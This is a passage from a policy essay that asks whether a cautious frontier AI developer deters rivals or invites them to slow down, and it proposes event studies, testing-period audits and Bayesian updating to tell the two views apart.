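| Copying of a costly practice that no law requires | A close rival adopts it within about a year | Rivals ignore it, or use its absence as a selling point | Dated commitments that outside evaluators confirm |
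| Stated reasons for entering or staying out | People who stayed out cite the leader's strength | Founders cite the leader's success or their fear of its power | Court records, share filings, interviews |
| Rivals' speed after the leader pauses or withholds a model | Rivals speed up to take its place, or pause too | Rivals slow down because they feel less pressure | Start dates of training runs, computing power spent on research |
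| Rivals praise safety or pacing | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |
| The total number of AI developers grows | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |
| A rival releases a strong model within weeks of the leader | Yes | Yes | Uninformative, because the work began months earlier |

### How to read the predictions

A pause by the leader would be hard to interpret because defenders of a careful leader expect different responses from rivals. Karnofsky's argument implies that rivals would take whatever the leader gave up and move faster, while Amodei's implies that some of them would pause too. The invitation view implies that rivals would relax.

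If rivals sped up, that would count against the invitation view. If they slowed down, we would need to know what they did with the extra time. A company following the leader's example should add safety work, whereas one that just felt less pressure might improve its product instead.

Sam Altman's support for pacing AI development is typical of events that don't help tell the two views apart. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected shifting focus to safety to have drawbacks but thought it would be worth it. He could have said this whether or not he meant to slow down.

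The events of 30 November also do little to tell the two views apart. Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model that day, and OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes OpenAI as echoing the call for guardrails. Evidence of what OpenAI then postponed or paid for would be more informative.

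When rivals copy a safety practice, this helps tell the two views apart only if the practice is costly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* distinguishes creating pressure to be safer from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. Customers already complain when a model is unreliable, so rivals would copy a good fix no matter who found it. Some decisions that look costly also end up attracting customers. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company stood up to the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Observers should therefore judge how costly a practice is before they know how customers respond.

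Two of Anthropic's recent steps would make good tests because no American law requires them. As an experiment, the company has committed to wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Publishing a safety policy is no longer a good test, because California and New York now require frontier developers to publish one and follow it, as *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains.

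Companies' stated reasons are more reliable in share filings than in interviews, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a filing, but lawyers also fill these documents with every risk they can think of. In its filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

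This is good evidence that Anthropic feels pressure from its competitors, but the invitation view is about the pressure Anthropic puts on them. OpenAI may sell shares to the public next year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Its filing would have to describe its competitors and could show how much it worries about Anthropic.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Very few companies develop frontier models, so there are few releases to compare. Suppose a rival normally tests a model for 40 days, with a standard deviation of 15, and cuts testing by 10 days when the leader's advantage grows. A researcher would need about 37 releases under a wide lead and 37 under a narrow one to have an 80% chance of detecting the cut at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 30-day cut would take only about five releases of each kind. Researchers could therefore detect a 30-day cut soon, but might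 miss a 10-day cut for years.

The leader can influence every other developer. Even a Chinese laboratory that has never shared a customer with Anthropic can read its papers and hear about its share price, so we can't use that laboratory to learn what would have happened without Anthropic.

Growth in total AI investment can hide a leader's effect on the number of newcomers. Suppose six companies each raise $1 billion to build frontier models in the year before a leader's advance, and nine do so in the year after. If total AI investment grew by 80% over the same period, we would have expected about eleven, so the leader may have kept some out even though the number rose.

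Developers also keep their best models private for months. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare the models Anthropic's staff could use with those the company had released. From late February to late September 2026, the private models were ahead by about 5 points on average. If a point on that scale means roughly what it does on Epoch AI's index, this is about four months of progress, far more than Anthropic's apparent lead over OpenAI.

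A company could therefore test a model for longer before release while its own staff used it with few precautions. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that, according to the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Outsiders may soon see even less. Parekh summarises an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their companies can safely release their most capable models, and that some are discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

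Developers know that people are watching, which makes any published measure easier to game. A company that wants to report a long testing period can start counting from an early version of the model. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that job applicants who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may cite a safety practice that matters little to them. Other companies, and any researcher who relied on what recruits said, would then get a false impression of how much the practice helps with recruiting.

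Several causes often act at once. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), the technology writer M. G. Siegler said the frontier looked "sort of paused". He also noted that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before release and that several AI leaders had endorsed a new standards body. Any company that slowed down that month might have been following a rival's example, waiting for the government, or between releases.

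The events may be too small to produce a visible response. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

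At the usual rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, three days correspond to about a tenth of a point, which no test could detect. Lifland expects the 14-day waiting period to have a larger effect. If the company kept the waiting period while AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

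The danger of a rival's model is also hard to measure. In announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. The results of a long laboratory trial it supported were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends. If Anthropic cannot tell how dangerous its own models are, an outsider will struggle to tell whether a rival has become more reckless or only more capable.

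### Studies that would help

An *event study* measures how prices move around a dated event. Researchers estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract that expected move from the actual one. Suppose a rival's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises 0.5% on the day the leader releases a model. The shares should rise 0.6%. If they fall 2% instead, the *abnormal return* is −2.6%. A negative abnormal return suggests that investors expect the leader to take some of the rival's profits, which supports the deterrence view. A positive one suggests that the release made the whole industry look more valuable, as the invitation view predicts.

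Economists have built the necessary calendars of release dates. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares 29 releases by five frontier developers with 36 by others. Shares that are sensitive to AI news outperformed less sensitive ones by a wider margin around the frontier releases than around the others. The study measures how AI news affects the wider stock market, but researchers could use the same dates to study rivals.

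Release dates also make market reactions hard to interpret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model on the same day in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 three days apart in February 2025. Nobody can separate the effects of releases that close together. Investors may also react late. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Part of that reaction was to DeepSeek's claim that training had been unusually cheap, not to what the model could do.

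The same paper covers the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, when contracts for betting on the future share prices of private companies fell 1.8% for Anthropic and 5.0% for OpenAI. The difference might mean investors thought Anthropic's position was safer, but these contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and a single event proves little.

Since 19 November researchers have been able to use Anthropic's actual share price. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that the shares fell 6% in early trading the next day, after a strong debut that had failed to revive enthusiasm for AI shares in general. Rivals are harder to study this way because some are small parts of large companies. If AI models made up a tenth of Alphabet's value, a 5% loss in that business would lower Alphabet's shares by only 0.5%, well within an ordinary day's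 movement. And share prices reflect expected profits, so researchers can learn little about safety from them.

Researchers could also compare investment in markets that the leader serves with investment in markets it does not, but this can overstate deterrence if money moves from one market to the other. Suppose that after a leader's advance in coding tools, yearly investment in coding start-ups rises from $10 billion to $14 billion, while investment in a similar product that the leader does not sell rises from $10 billion to $16 billion. The leader seems to have kept $2 billion out of coding. But if both would have reached $15 billion without the advance, and $1 billion moved from coding to the other product, the leader kept only $1 billion out of coding and nothing out of AI as a whole.

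Comparing countries has a similar weakness. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, but export controls and state funding also make China different, and Chinese developers have apparently learned from Claude anyway.

None of these designs separates the effect of a leader's caution from the effect of its success. Researchers would have to compare how rivals react to equally large advances by a careful company and a careless one. The nearest recent case is xAI, which led briefly in July 2025 and now has a failing safety grade. If OpenAI and Google cut their testing as much after xAI's Grok 4 as after a comparable Claude release, the leader's caution made no difference to the pressure they felt. Their internal records might show whether they did, though one brief lead would still be weak evidence.

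People on both sides could help by writing down in advance what they expect. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks Anthropic's staff to "pre-register what kind of evidence would cause you to leave". It also asks them how likely Anthropic's broken promises would be if its leaders cared mainly about winning, and how likely if they were sincere. Any other piece of evidence should be judged the same way, by how likely it would be under each view.

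Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. In April it reported in its policy's change log that it had met two of them, by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both goals are easy to check, but neither provides evidence about rivals. A commitment from a rival would be more useful. For example, a rival could promise to adopt a 14-day waiting period within three months if evaluators confirm that Anthropic has kept to its own.

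Commitments are also easier to judge if the company says beforehand when it may change them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the same forum, notes that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Many readers missed this and took the later change as a broken promise.

### What outsiders can see

Release dates, test scores, funding rounds, share prices and written safety policies are public. Researchers could use them to start on the funding row of the table today. Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI, have both sold shares to the public, so they have to publish accounts.

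OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish figures on how fast their models are improving. Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that they disagree about the unit of measurement and the level at which to slow down. Each company's figures could still show whether it sped up or slowed down after the other acted, but comparing their speeds directly would require a common unit.

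The rows about testing time, safety spending and pauses depend mostly on private information. For example, Rojas's figure of more than 100 employees would be more informative if we knew how many technical staff Anthropic has and how many already worked on safety. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI or Google has made a similar move.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would make testing time measurable. A developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The hash would not reveal the weights, but it would stop the developer from testing one model and using another. A public list of filing and release dates would show whether testing got shorter after a rival's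 advance, unless every company tested for only the legal minimum.

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could collect some of the same information without a new law. They would need permission to publish a few numbers, such as days of testing and the share of computing power used for safety, for several releases in a row.

### Working through one update

Suppose a reader thinks the two views are equally likely, and by the end of 2027 OpenAI or Google adopts a waiting period like Anthropic's that no law requires, and outside evaluators confirm it. The reader had put the chance of this at 30% if the deterrence view is right and 10% if the invitation view is right. These probabilities are invented.

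By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two chances:

1/1 × 0.30/0.10 = 3/1.

If a rival adopts the practice, a reader who started at 50% should raise the probability of the deterrence view to 75%, and one who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should raise it to about 43% (3 to 4). If no rival adopts it, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.90, and the reader who started at 50% should drop only to about 44%, because neither view made adoption likely.

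Praise for pacing would change the same reader's estimate far less. If such praise is 95% likely under one view and 90% likely under the other, a reader who gave the first view a 50% chance would raise it to about 51%.

The move to 75% is right only if nothing else pushed rivals towards the practice. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a serious accident, and that an accident would give a 90% chance of adoption on either view. The overall chance of adoption is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%, on the deterrence view, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, on the invitation view. A reader who saw the adoption but did not know whether there had been an accident should move only to about 62%. If the reader then learned that there had been no accident, the figure would return to 75%.

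The leader may also make little difference either way. If a reader initially assigns 30% to each view and 40% to this third possibility, the overall chance of adoption is 15%. After adoption, the deterrence view rises to 50%, the invitation view falls to about 17%, and the third possibility falls to 33%.

If a reader considers only the two views, three independent events that favor one view as strongly as a confirmed adoption with no accident would raise confidence in it from 50% to about 96%. If each event might have involved an accident, reaching 95% would take about six. Three companies that watch one another closely and answer to the same government will not produce many independent events.
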